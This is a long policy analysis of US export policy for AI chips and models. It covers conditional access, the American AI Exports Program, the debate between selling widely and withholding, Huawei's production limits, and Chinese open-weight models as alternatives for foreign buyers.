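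Joint decisions by several governments can weaken or strengthen enforcement, depending on the voting rule. Suppose a state deciding alone would correctly cut off 80% of recipients that cheated and wrongly cut off 20% of those that did not. If three such states voted independently and had to be unanimous, they would cut off only 51% of cheaters, but fewer than 1% of compliant recipients. If a majority were enough, they would cut off about 90% of cheaters and 10% of compliant recipients, which is better than the single state on both counts. Majority voting would therefore give recipients more reason to comply and less reason to fear a mistake, but not if the other two states always followed Washington.

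For joint rules to bind the United States too, it would have to give up its power to cut countries off on its own. It has a reason to consider this, because its controls need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which could ask for a vote in return. Recipients have much less to bargain with. Belfield's agreement needs the active participation of only a few producing states, and Belfield expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their access, much as critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty resent its division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states. A treaty could therefore make cutoffs less arbitrary, but recipients would not have an equal say unless they had votes on the standards as well as a share of the benefits.

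### Three factual claims

The case for conditional access depends on three factual claims: recipients lack good alternatives, someone can check compliance, and the supplier keeps its word.

Officials in January 2025 based the first claim on the state of Chinese chipmaking at the time, and Carnegie's analysts warned that the leverage could erode as China learned to produce advanced chips at scale. Belfield thought in 2024 that such production was years if not decades away. O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined.

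Ansari finds that export controls themselves include no checks on compliance after a sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) identifies ways to check a chip's location, users and uses that the government, exporters or accredited auditors could put into practice within about a year. The two findings are compatible, since the methods exist but the rules do not yet require them. Checking compliance with a safety standard would be harder, because an inspector would have to judge whether a developer had tested a model properly as well as check where its chips were.

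The third claim concerns the supplier's own conduct, which longer-term schemes depend on more. A company deciding whether to meet the Diffusion Framework's conditions had to trust the United States for about three years. A state joining Belfield's agreement would have to regulate its developers and open its data centers to inspectors, trusting that several US presidents in succession would keep sending the chips.

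## The case for selling widely and the case for withholding

Some critics of conditional access want the United States to sell chips and models to almost every country with few conditions. Others want the largest chip clusters to stay in the United States or with its closest allies, even when a buyer elsewhere accepts every condition. Each group believes its approach would do more to keep the United States ahead of China.

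### The argument for selling widely

The Trump administration has broadly taken the first view since it dropped the AI Diffusion Framework. David Sacks, an investor, defended that view as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency during the Gulf agreements of May 2025. According to Reuters, he left that post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers. He still seems to have influence, since CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) called him a top Trump adviser on AI in September. Nvidia had the most sales to lose under the framework, and the research firm Kharon noted when BIS abandoned it that Nvidia was the most prominent of the companies that had spoken out against it.

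Supporters of wide selling object first that caps offend partners. A government may take a cap as a sign that Washington distrusts it, even if its companies would never have bought that many chips. Supporters also object to the paperwork. The economist Sebastien Laye complained in *Trump’s Middle East trip has helped strengthen AI deals in the region* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that the framework turned every overseas shipment into a "Kafkaesque license chase".

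They also argue that each refused sale helps a Chinese competitor. An order gives a chipmaker money for its next design. The customer's programmers then learn to write software for its chips, and the bugs they find help make those chips more useful to the next customer. Much of Nvidia's strength comes from the many years developers have spent building on CUDA, the software for programming its chips. American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* finds that broad US controls slowed Chinese AI but also pushed Beijing to develop its own chips and software, and ceded influence in the Gulf to China. If Chinese systems ran a Gulf city's cameras or industrial plants, Beijing could use them for surveillance.

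The most ambitious argument for selling widely is that market share itself gives the United States leverage. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries run on American chips and software would find it expensive to switch, so the United States would have influence there even without writing conditions into the sale. Some also expect American practices to spread with American products. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that US standards for using and developing AI will spread abroad with the technology. The institute, a think tank allied with Trump, still wants exports to be subject to rigorous and consistent security rules.

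Sacks did not propose that either. Georgia Adamson, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that Sacks saw diversion as a problem that security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach could easily solve. Laye wanted buyers to cut their ties with China, avoid Huawei equipment, and accept location checks and regular inspections. In practice, then, the dispute with supporters of conditional access is mostly about caps, published requirements for every buyer, and how much proof the supplier should demand.

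### The American AI Exports Program

The administration has tried to put this view into practice mainly through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered on July 23, 2025, to promote US AI exports and reduce other countries' reliance on AI from US adversaries. The Commerce Department has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program, using the administration's term "super intelligence".

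Under the program, groups of US companies put together packages that the government helps to sell. A "pre-set" consortium must offer a full stack, meaning every layer a customer needs to use AI. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists AI hardware, data center storage, models, cybersecurity measures and applications for particular industries. Commerce also asks for data pipelines, the systems that collect and prepare data for models. A consortium can have any number of members, and one "anchor" member leads it.

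*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package from Salesforce, a US business software company, that runs on the company's own cloud platform. It includes data management software, models from Salesforce and other developers, and a system for building AI agents. A foreign ministry could buy all this from one group to automate its handling of citizens' requests, without owning any advanced chips.

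US diplomats present the packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu". Consortia can receive government help winning contracts, faster reviews of export licenses, and referrals for federal financing. Their proposals may request loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, and insurance against political risk. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) notes that designation does not guarantee any of these benefits.

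Most of the program's requirements apply to sellers. The packages may not include Chinese companies or technology. When Commerce decides whether to designate a package, it considers export controls, the uses of the technology and cybersecurity, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). A buyer agrees to purchase American products but does not have to accept a list of conditions like the one for validated end users. It can also choose single layers from the menu instead of the whole package. But the ordinary export rules still apply, so an exporter that included advanced chips in a sale to Saudi Arabia would need a license, and BIS could attach conditions to it.

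The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted Commerce to make this openness explicit. In its comment to the department, *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program* (Omaar 2025), it asked officials to state that the program exists to expand US companies' ability to export, not to "gatekeep" them. It also advised them to sell the packages on their economic and security benefits, without appeals to American values. Some people who do not oppose controls support export promotion too. *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a comment from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes the effort as a chance for the United States to cement its lead over China.

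By late 2026 the program had a catalog but almost no sales record. Commerce received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It named the first 33 consortia on November 16, nearly 16 months after Trump's order. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reports that 19 companies anchor these consortia. Applications opened on November 30 for an "on-demand" track, which lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering every layer. Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) identifies a project in South Korea as the first the program marketed. The large chip sales to the Gulf went through BIS licensing, so they are not evidence that the program works.

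Winter-Levy and Tawil share the program's aims but think its design makes them hard to achieve. To increase exports, it has to support deals that would not happen otherwise, which are the most likely to lack a sound business case. To take markets from China, it has to compete in countries where China is a credible supplier, and governments there are the most eager to keep the option of buying from either country. They think Washington leaves these choices to whichever companies apply, and may end up assisting deals that industry would have made anyway. They would concentrate on swing states and on uses that are hard to abandon once adopted. They would also make support depend on customer verification, cybersecurity and measures against chip smuggling, which would reintroduce conditional access through the program.

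### Is market share leverage?

The acceptance test can represent dependence as a switching cost that lowers the value of the recipient's best alternative. In the earlier example, that alternative was worth 60 and the recipient's margin was 30. Suppose that after several years of building on US technology, leaving would also cost the recipient 25 in new software, retraining and disruption. The alternative is then worth 35, and the margin grows to 55. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss from breaking the terms rises from 9 to 16.5.

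Supporters of wide selling are right that dependence creates leverage, but a buyer that accepts inspections becomes just as dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software as one that buys without them. Dependence is therefore a reason to sell without conditions only to buyers that would have refused a conditional sale.

Such buyers could exist. A state whose alternative is worth 95 would reject US chips if conditions reduced their value from 100 to 90, but would accept them without conditions. After a few years, the same switching cost of 25 would reduce its alternative to 70, and the United States could then impose conditions that reduced the chips' value by up to 30. But the buyer can foresee this strategy. A government that expects demanding terms later will value the offer less now, or will keep a second supplier so that its switching costs stay low.

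Just Security reports that India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because of the US move away from rules-based exports. The hedging began under an administration that had removed India's cap, so removing the cap was not enough to reassure India. Predictable conditions might make a country more comfortable with dependence than unconditional sales that a later president could restrict.

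Suppliers can also come to depend on their customers. If foreign customers provide a large share of Nvidia's income, cutting them off would hurt the company and its shareholders, who would lobby against it. Selling widely might therefore give the United States more leverage over its customers but make it less willing to use it. Nvidia would lose the least during a chip shortage, when it could sell the chips to other buyers.

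A buyer also depends more on its chip supplier than on its hosted model supplier, because it can replace the model supplier more cheaply. The program lets buyers take single layers, which makes it easier to mix suppliers. Salesforce offers models from several developers, which is useful but also makes it easier to leave any one developer.

The claim that selling products abroad spreads safety standards is strongest for hosted models, because the developer's safeguards apply wherever the customer lives. It is much weaker for chips, because a data center in Riyadh or Jakarta can use the same Nvidia chips to train a carefully tested model or an untested one. Sacks has said that developers are responsible for making sure their technology is safe, and told CBS that he thought fear of AI was "becoming a panic". A government that takes this view is unlikely to use its market share to require safety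 testing abroad.

Advocates of conditions also answer the other two arguments. Countries felt insulted largely because they were ranked, and a supplier could offer all of them the same terms or move more of them into the top tier. A conditional offer loses a sale only if the buyer rejects the conditions, and a Chinese competitor gains the order only if it has chips to spare. A Chinese company that already sells all the chips it can make to domestic customers would have to take some from them to fill a foreign order. It might still earn a higher price or gain a foothold abroad, but the sale would not increase its output right away.

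The administration has also tried to make Chinese chips less attractive. When it abandoned the framework in May 2025, it warned companies around the world about using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. According to Kharon, BIS presumed that even storing or servicing them was illegal, because Huawei had probably made them with US technology and without permission. For a buyer that took the warning seriously, the best alternative to US chips would become less valuable. The Biden administration had reduced buyers' alternatives by restricting US chips, and the Trump administration tried to reduce them by threatening companies that used Chinese chips. This way of selling widely depends partly on coercion, even if most of the sales carry few conditions.

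### The argument for withholding

Supporters of withholding, including Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and some members of Congress, think the location of the largest clusters matters more than the terms attached to them. They would allow ordinary sales, such as a few hundred chips to a university in Brazil, but a data center large enough to train a frontier model would have to be in the United States or a close ally.

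Many critics in Congress want better conditions on sales rather than an end to them. After the Gulf agreements of May 2025, a group of Senate Democrats condemned "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions" and called for guardrails on sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked for scrutiny and "verifiable guardrails". A critic who doubts that such guardrails can work, however, has to oppose the sale.

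Janet Egan of the think tank CNAS told The Cipher Brief that inspections and location tracking could manage smuggling fairly well, but that remote access was the greater concern because a Chinese customer can rent chips through a shell company. She said that even US cloud companies had no legal duty to examine closely who was using their chips, and that checking becomes harder when a company in another country does it. She also pointed to TSMC, which had strong reasons to be careful but still made many chips that ended up with Huawei, because the customer that ordered them was a front.

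Adamson added that a supplier is unlikely to get chips back soon after exporting them. Mistakes therefore last longer than they would with a hosted model. The United States can approve a large order a year after wrongly refusing it, but if it wrongly approves one, the buyer may keep the cluster for years.

A scandal in November 2026 gave critics new reasons to worry about enforcement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026). He was back in the job by November 23, according to Smith, Detrow and Jarenwattananon's *Ex-White House AI advisor weighs in on national security* (2026). The scandal revived the debate over whether the United States does enough to keep advanced chips from China, but it does not show whether conditions on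 foreign data centers work.

A dispute inside the administration was more relevant. In *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, Schifrin (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department writes and enforces the controls. Two days after the remote access rule took effect, PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quoted him as saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". He had alleged a serious failure only about a week earlier, and no one could yet have known whether the new rule worked.

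### Power over the supplier

Supporters of withholding also fear that a host state could use a large cluster against the country that supplied it. The host controls the land, the electricity and the police. Egan noted that the UAE and Saudi Arabia can override their own legislation overnight. This appeals to a company that needs a power line quickly, but it also means that no local law would reliably protect the company if the government wanted something from it. Without seizing any servers, a host could threaten to cut the power or demand that a US company serve a certain customer.

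The threat from a host country depends on how much of a company's computing power is there. If a US cloud company has a million H100s and 70,000 of them are in one country, losing them would be painful but manageable. If 300,000 are there, the host could disrupt almost a third of the company's business, and the company would have a strong motive to lobby Washington on the host's behalf.

Adamson raised a longer-term concern, warning that "today's allies are potentially tomorrow's competitors", and did not want the United States to give up the bargaining power of its chips too quickly. A state with a huge cluster can train its own models, attract researchers and sell computing power to its neighbors. It would then need the United States less and could set its own conditions.

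In May 2025 some experts expected the world's largest data centers to be in the Middle East within a few years, but that had not happened by late 2026. The Commerce Department approved 35,000 GB300 chips for G42. If each matches about two and a half H100s, together they have about an eighth of the computing power of the largest data center Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. But the July 2026 rule for the UAE lifted the 35,000-chip limit.

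### Chips and power at home

The last argument for withholding is that chips sold abroad can't be used in the United States. Suppose that manufacturers can make 100 chips, US companies want 90 and foreign buyers want 40. If the foreign buyers get all 40, only 60 remain and US companies are 30 short. The example is realistic because high-bandwidth memory is in short supply. BIS has accepted the principle by tying each seller's H200 sales to China to its US shipments.

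The conclusion changes if electricity is the scarcer resource. If US data centers could power only 60 of the 100 chips, exporting the other 40 would not reduce US companies' computing power, because those chips would have stood idle at home. Egan said in 2025 that construction in the United States was starting to stall because of regulation and limited energy and permits. US cloud companies made the same case for building in the Gulf, where they hoped to find both power and capital.

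Evidence on speed weakens that case for the UAE. Even before the Iran war, the Just Security analysts estimated that the UAE was only about two months ahead of the United States in connecting a data center, a gain that would hardly justify placing a frontier cluster within range of Iranian missiles. But the estimate covers sites of one size, and the Gulf might still be able to offer more total power than US grids can spare.

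Who owns the chips also matters. A US company can use its chips in Abu Dhabi to serve American customers over a network, so the United States can still benefit from them, which might not be true of chips sold to G42. According to Adamson, US cloud companies were to operate about 80% of the computing capacity going to the UAE.

### Can conditions meet these concerns?

Advocates of conditional access reply that the conditions can include limits on location and size. Under the AI Diffusion Framework, a US company could place only a limited share of its computing power in any one middle-tier country and needed permission to train frontier models there. These rules directly addressed the power of host states, and the Trump administration removed them because it wanted to sell more widely. Advocates of withholding could therefore support a strict version of conditional access, with size limits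 that buyers cannot avoid by accepting better security.

Advocates also have some evidence that the security measures are real. Adamson visited a data center in the UAE and described its controls as robust in many ways, although she thought the Commerce Department needed the capacity to keep checking them. Despite her doubts, Egan thought sufficient guardrails would be "very difficult but not impossible". She wanted the United States to be the partner of choice for computing power while keeping the largest data centers, so her position combines conditional sales with limited withholding.

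Finally, refusing a state outright removes any reason for it to cooperate, because it has no access to lose. The United States could not ask it to remove Huawei equipment or open its data centers to inspectors, as it asked G42 to do. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* adds that blanket bans make US industry less competitive, and proposes stricter rules for the technologies that are easiest to smuggle or misuse. But it concedes that current oversight and enforcement leave little alternative to broad restrictions, which is close to the case for withholding.

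Withholding could have one advantage for safety. If all the largest training runs took place in the United States, Congress could require developers to test their models without negotiating with any other government. Under conditional access, each host country would have to agree to the testing, and someone would have to check that it was done. The advantage exists only if the United States passes such rules, and its government has shown much more interest in protecting chips than in regulating what companies train on them.

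### Where the two critics contradict each other

The two groups of critics disagree about what happens when the United States turns away a foreign buyer. Supporters of selling widely expect the buyer to build its data center anyway with Chinese chips, while supporters of withholding expect it to build something much smaller or rent computing power from the United States. If the buyer does get the chips, the first group expects it to become dependent on the United States, while the second expects the United States to become vulnerable to the buyer.

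Both views contain a tension. Supporters of wide selling say that conditions are dangerous because buyers can easily go elsewhere, and that sales create leverage because buyers will find it hard to leave later. Both claims can be true if switching costs grow quickly, but a buyer with a good alternative is also best able to avoid dependence. Supporters of withholding say that the United States can safely refuse because buyers have nowhere else to go. But such buyers would also accept the strictest conditions and lose the most by breaking them, so the case for refusing them has to rest on the difficulty of enforcement or the host country's power.

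What Chinese companies can supply would therefore change the results of all three policies.

| Policy | If Chinese suppliers can fill large foreign orders | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Selling widely | The United States keeps customers it would otherwise lose, but they can still leave | The United States gives up conditions that buyers would have accepted |
| Conditional access | Buyers accept only light conditions | Buyers accept demanding conditions, if the supplier can check them |
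| Withholding | The clusters are built anyway, with Chinese chips | Large clusters stay in the United States and allied countries |

Which critic is right depends most on how many competitive chips Chinese companies can deliver to foreign buyers over the next few years, after meeting demand at home. If they can deliver many, withholding mostly leads the buyer to build the cluster with another supplier's chips. If they can deliver few, the United States loses little by refusing a sale during a shortage, and the warning that each lost sale builds a competitor is much weaker.

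Whether to sell widely or withhold could depend on the size of the order. A Chinese company might be able to supply a few thousand chips for a ministry's data center but not the hundreds of thousands needed for a frontier cluster. Selling widely would then make sense for small orders, where Chinese companies can compete, and the case for withholding would be strongest for the largest orders, where a buyer that Washington turned away could not find another supplier.

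## Do recipients turn to other suppliers?

Critics of conditional access warn that buyers who dislike American terms will turn to Chinese suppliers. As of September 2026, no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, although Malaysia was seriously considering it. Switching is easier for models, because anyone can download many of the best Chinese ones for free.

### How many chips Huawei can make

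Huawei, which sells its AI processors under the name Ascend, is the main alternative supplier of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei will therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Its output for the whole year would provide about 1.25 times the computing power of the largest AI data center in mid-2026.

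*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025) reports that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire treated 800,000 as an extreme case, but it is now Epoch AI's central estimate. Foreign parts probably explain much of the difference between these estimates. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US rules, and Chinese firms stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. McGuire, who favors tight controls, estimated that even in the extreme case Huawei would have only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power, so Huawei is far behind Nvidia whichever count is right.

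Memory limits how many more chips Huawei can make. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, but there would be no memory for many of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. It could therefore have fewer chips to sell in 2027 than in 2026, unless it smuggles parts or uses slower memory. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, far fewer than Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

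Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei add a little computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, have produced the equivalent of about 904,000 H100s to date. Alibaba's chip unit has sold about 470,000 chips, Baidu's 200,000, Cambricon 170,000 and Hygon 160,000, but these four account for less than a fifth of the total computing power.

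Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT on paper. Assuming prices of $20,000 for the Huawei chip and $40,000 for the B300, Epoch AI finds that a buyer gets about 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar from Nvidia. But the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate answers. A government that wants to run a chatbot for its civil servants would therefore give up less by choosing Huawei than a company that wants to train a frontier model would.

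Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

### What is left for export

Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make. Huawei forecasts $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, because of orders from Chinese firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, half of the roughly 320,000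 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Chinese firms also rent chips abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's median estimate of this rented capacity is about a million H100s, more than all Chinese makers have produced to date. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million, but even the low end is large. Chinese companies rent so much computing power that China would have to go short at home to equip large data centers abroad. In late 2025, McGuire found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and operated any large AI cluster outside China.

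Huawei can fill small orders more easily. A tenth of its output for 2026 would equal 88,000 H100s, enough for more than 80 projects of the size it offered Egypt that summer. The Straits Times notes that Beijing backs a campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad, and the government could press Huawei to fill some foreign orders before domestic ones. Chinese supply is therefore too small for frontier clusters in several countries, but it could serve many ministries.

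### Huawei's offers abroad

Huawei's known offers have been small. In 2025 it offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand chips, all of its second-best model because it was making too few of the better 910C. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that by August 2026 the company had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal.

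| Date | Market | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The Gulf and Southeast Asia | About 2,000 chips of the second-best model | No completed sale |
| June 2026 | Latin America | Possible use of the newest Ascend chips in Huawei's own cloud | Under study, with no timeline |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 chips for government data centers | Egypt announced a data center with Nvidia technology in September |
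| September 2026 | Malaysia | 910C chips for a national AI project | Government leaning toward Huawei, nothing signed |
| November 2026 | Cloud customers outside China | Rental of Ascend 950 clusters | Service opened on November 30 |

The Egyptian bid came closest to a contest between the two suppliers. Huawei offered 1,408 of its top chips for training models and 600 more for running them, with a 12-month build. Together they would have matched about 1,000 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Framework, the strictest general rule the United States has published, a single Egyptian buyer could have received 1,700 H100s a year without a license, so the rule would not have stopped American companies from matching the offer.

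The US State Department tried to put together a bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to rival Huawei's before Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Cairo on September 1. Xi and Egypt's president agreed to expand cooperation on AI. Soon afterwards, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data center (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). If its owners spend even $400 million of that on Nvidia B300 chips, the site will have more than 30 times the computing power that Huawei offered. The deal suggests that Chinese offers prompt better American ones, but Egypt could still buy from both.

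Malaysia may turn to Huawei. *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that the government is considering the 910C as the basis of a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data. Supply would not be the obstacle, because even if Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, it would buy about 25,000, less than 2% of Huawei's output for the year.

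Renting out chips could become a more important way for Chinese suppliers to reach foreign customers than selling them. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 rental service reached foreign customers two months after Chinese ones. A customer can rent for a month to see how the chips perform, without building a data center. Huawei may also use its Ascend chips in its Latin American data centers, although *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) quotes the regional head of its cloud business as saying that the newest chips were "still in the early stages" in China.

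### The US warning about Ascend chips

Foreign buyers also have to consider US law. BIS issued guidance on Chinese AI chips on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework. The guidance rests on General Prohibition 10, which forbids buying, using, storing, servicing or otherwise dealing in an item with the knowledge that someone has broken US export rules in connection with it.

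BIS reasoned that Chinese companies probably designed their advanced chips with US software or made them on equipment that depends on US technology. The foreign direct product rule would then cover the chips wherever they were made. Because Huawei and several other Chinese companies are under US trade restrictions, making the chips for them without a license would be a violation, and a foreign company that knowingly used those chips would also be in violation.

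BIS named three chips that it would presume to be covered by its guidance, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The list is not exhaustive, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The guidance concerns any chip above the US control threshold whose designer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. The Ascend 950DT came later, but its total processing performance of about 8,000 is well over the main threshold of 4,800, so a buyer could not safely assume it is exempt.

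A company that wants to use a chip such as Huawei's Ascend is supposed to ask its supplier for proof of two authorizations, one for transferring the production technology from the designer to the factory and one for transferring the finished chip back. Huawei is unlikely to have either. BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip only to test what it can do, so a government can examine Ascend chips but would risk enforcement if it built a ministry's data center using them.

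The threat is strongest against companies that need American goods. A Malaysian telecom operator that also buys Nvidia chips would risk losing them, while a ministry with no American suppliers would risk much less. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) notes that no government has yet openly defied the guidance. If Malaysia signs, BIS will have to choose between punishing a friendly government and letting others conclude that it won't enforce its warning.

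It is hard to tell how many sales the warning has prevented, because Huawei had few chips to export in 2025 and might have sold just as few without the warning.

### Open-weight models are easier to get

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's in performance, and expects the gap to stay at three to four years through 2030. The best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, when its weights had been public for a month.

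Chips and open-weight models also differ in supply. Huawei has to make each chip and choose which customer gets it. A developer has to release a model's weights only once for any government to be able to download them, so demand inside China doesn't reduce the supply for foreign users.

A government that sees an open-weight model as a close substitute for an American hosted one will accept only light conditions. A supplier country that demands more will lose the user, and its customs officers will not detect the switch because nothing is shipped. The conditions therefore give the supplier influence mainly while its model is ahead. If open-weight models take six months to match a new closed model, for example, a government that rejects the terms would have the same abilities six months later, with no obligations.

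Open-weight substitutes also fall outside the safety standards. Gomes reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that users could remove a model's safeguards within minutes, using a few dozen training examples. A US developer can monitor a hosted model for misuse, but it has no control over a Chinese model running on a foreign government's own servers. A safety condition that drives users to open-weight models could therefore leave them with fewer safeguards than an unconditional offer of hosted access.

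Gomes argues that restrictions already push users beyond anyone's oversight. The paper's evidence includes a US case against a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had found employees using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns a government that rejected American conditions and switched to an open-weight model.

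Nobody has a reliable measure of how widely people outside China use Chinese models. Developers can count downloads, but one download may serve a student or a whole ministry, and users often modify a model and share the result under another name. By 2025 Hugging Face, a US website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models, many of them modified versions of others. Gomes cites the Qwen3.5 family, which Alibaba released in February 2026 and which includes small versions that people can run on their own machines.

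These models weaken a bargain less when the recipient needs advanced chips to run them. Small versions run on ordinary hardware, but a government needs advanced chips to serve a large one to millions of citizens, so the United States regains through chips some of the leverage it loses over models. But Chinese suppliers can offer some of those chips too. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that companies in China have begun to run open-weight models on Huawei and Cambricon hardware.

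The other limit is that leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips. Many rent these chips abroad, so the US rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 could slow their next generation of models. If so, they would fall further behind American developers, and American conditions on access would regain some of their force. The rule cannot affect models that people have already downloaded.

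### Four ways to respond

A recipient that dislikes the terms can accept them, press for better ones, buy from several suppliers or try to build its own industry. Most of the states discussed here have done more than one.

G42's removal of Huawei equipment is the clearest case of a recipient accepting conditions. The company made that choice in 2023, when Huawei could not offer nearly as many chips as G42 wanted. Saudi Arabia's Humain also accepted security and reporting requirements for its chips in 2025. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Trump's AI thaw* adds that Gulf policymakers had preferred American technology all along. That preference helped the United States, but it also makes the Gulf cases a poor guide to countries that don't share it.

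Pressing for better terms has worked for the UAE, which went from individual licenses to a list of approved buyers in July 2026. But the UAE could point to the war with Iran and to its investments in the United States, arguments that few other countries have. Egypt got a large American project soon after considering a Huawei bid, though nobody outside the talks can be sure the bid caused it. In the acceptance test, a rival bid that raises the value of the alternative from 60 to 80 halves the burden the buyer will tolerate, even if the buyer never purchases a Chinese chip. Some governments may therefore invite Huawei to bid without intending to choose it.

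States commonly buy from several suppliers, but they often split their purchases by type of technology. The Gulf states, for example, buy their most powerful computers from American companies but some of their cameras from Chinese ones. Lee reports that the broadcaster MBN has recorded dozens of agreements since 2018 between Chinese technology companies and partners in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, many of them for surveillance and smart-city systems. The largest with a disclosed value is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a Hong Kong facial recognition company. By comparison, the 35,000 Nvidia chips that the United States approved for G42 in November 2025 would cost about $1.4 billion at $40,000 each.

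Gulf investors have also put money into Europe. Just Security reports that the Emirati investment firm MGX recently increased its commitment to a Paris data center anchored by the French AI developer Mistral, and that the oil company Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing firm Pasqal. The three analysts see both investments as attempts to keep options open outside the American and Chinese industries. Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, but it cannot give Mistral the same order.

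Working with European partners does less to reduce dependence on US chips. An Italian supercomputer that G42 is building with iGenius will follow European laws but run on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. BIS could refuse to license new chips or replacement parts for such a site. The partnership therefore protects better against a US order to a cloud company than against an export ban.

The American company Oracle and China's ByteDance are developing a computing cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk counts it among the largest sources of computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. The Malaysian government could thus process its own data on Chinese chips while a Chinese company uses American chips in the same country.

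Countries that build a domestic AI industry usually build models rather than chips. The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon Arabic, a language model trained on several Arabic dialects, in May 2025, and Abu Dhabi has a university devoted to AI. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workers were educated domestically, compared with nearly 70% of those in the United States, so the UAE would struggle to keep its developers if the war drove foreigners away. Just Security also finds that most new Gulf deals apply existing technology rather than try to match the best models.

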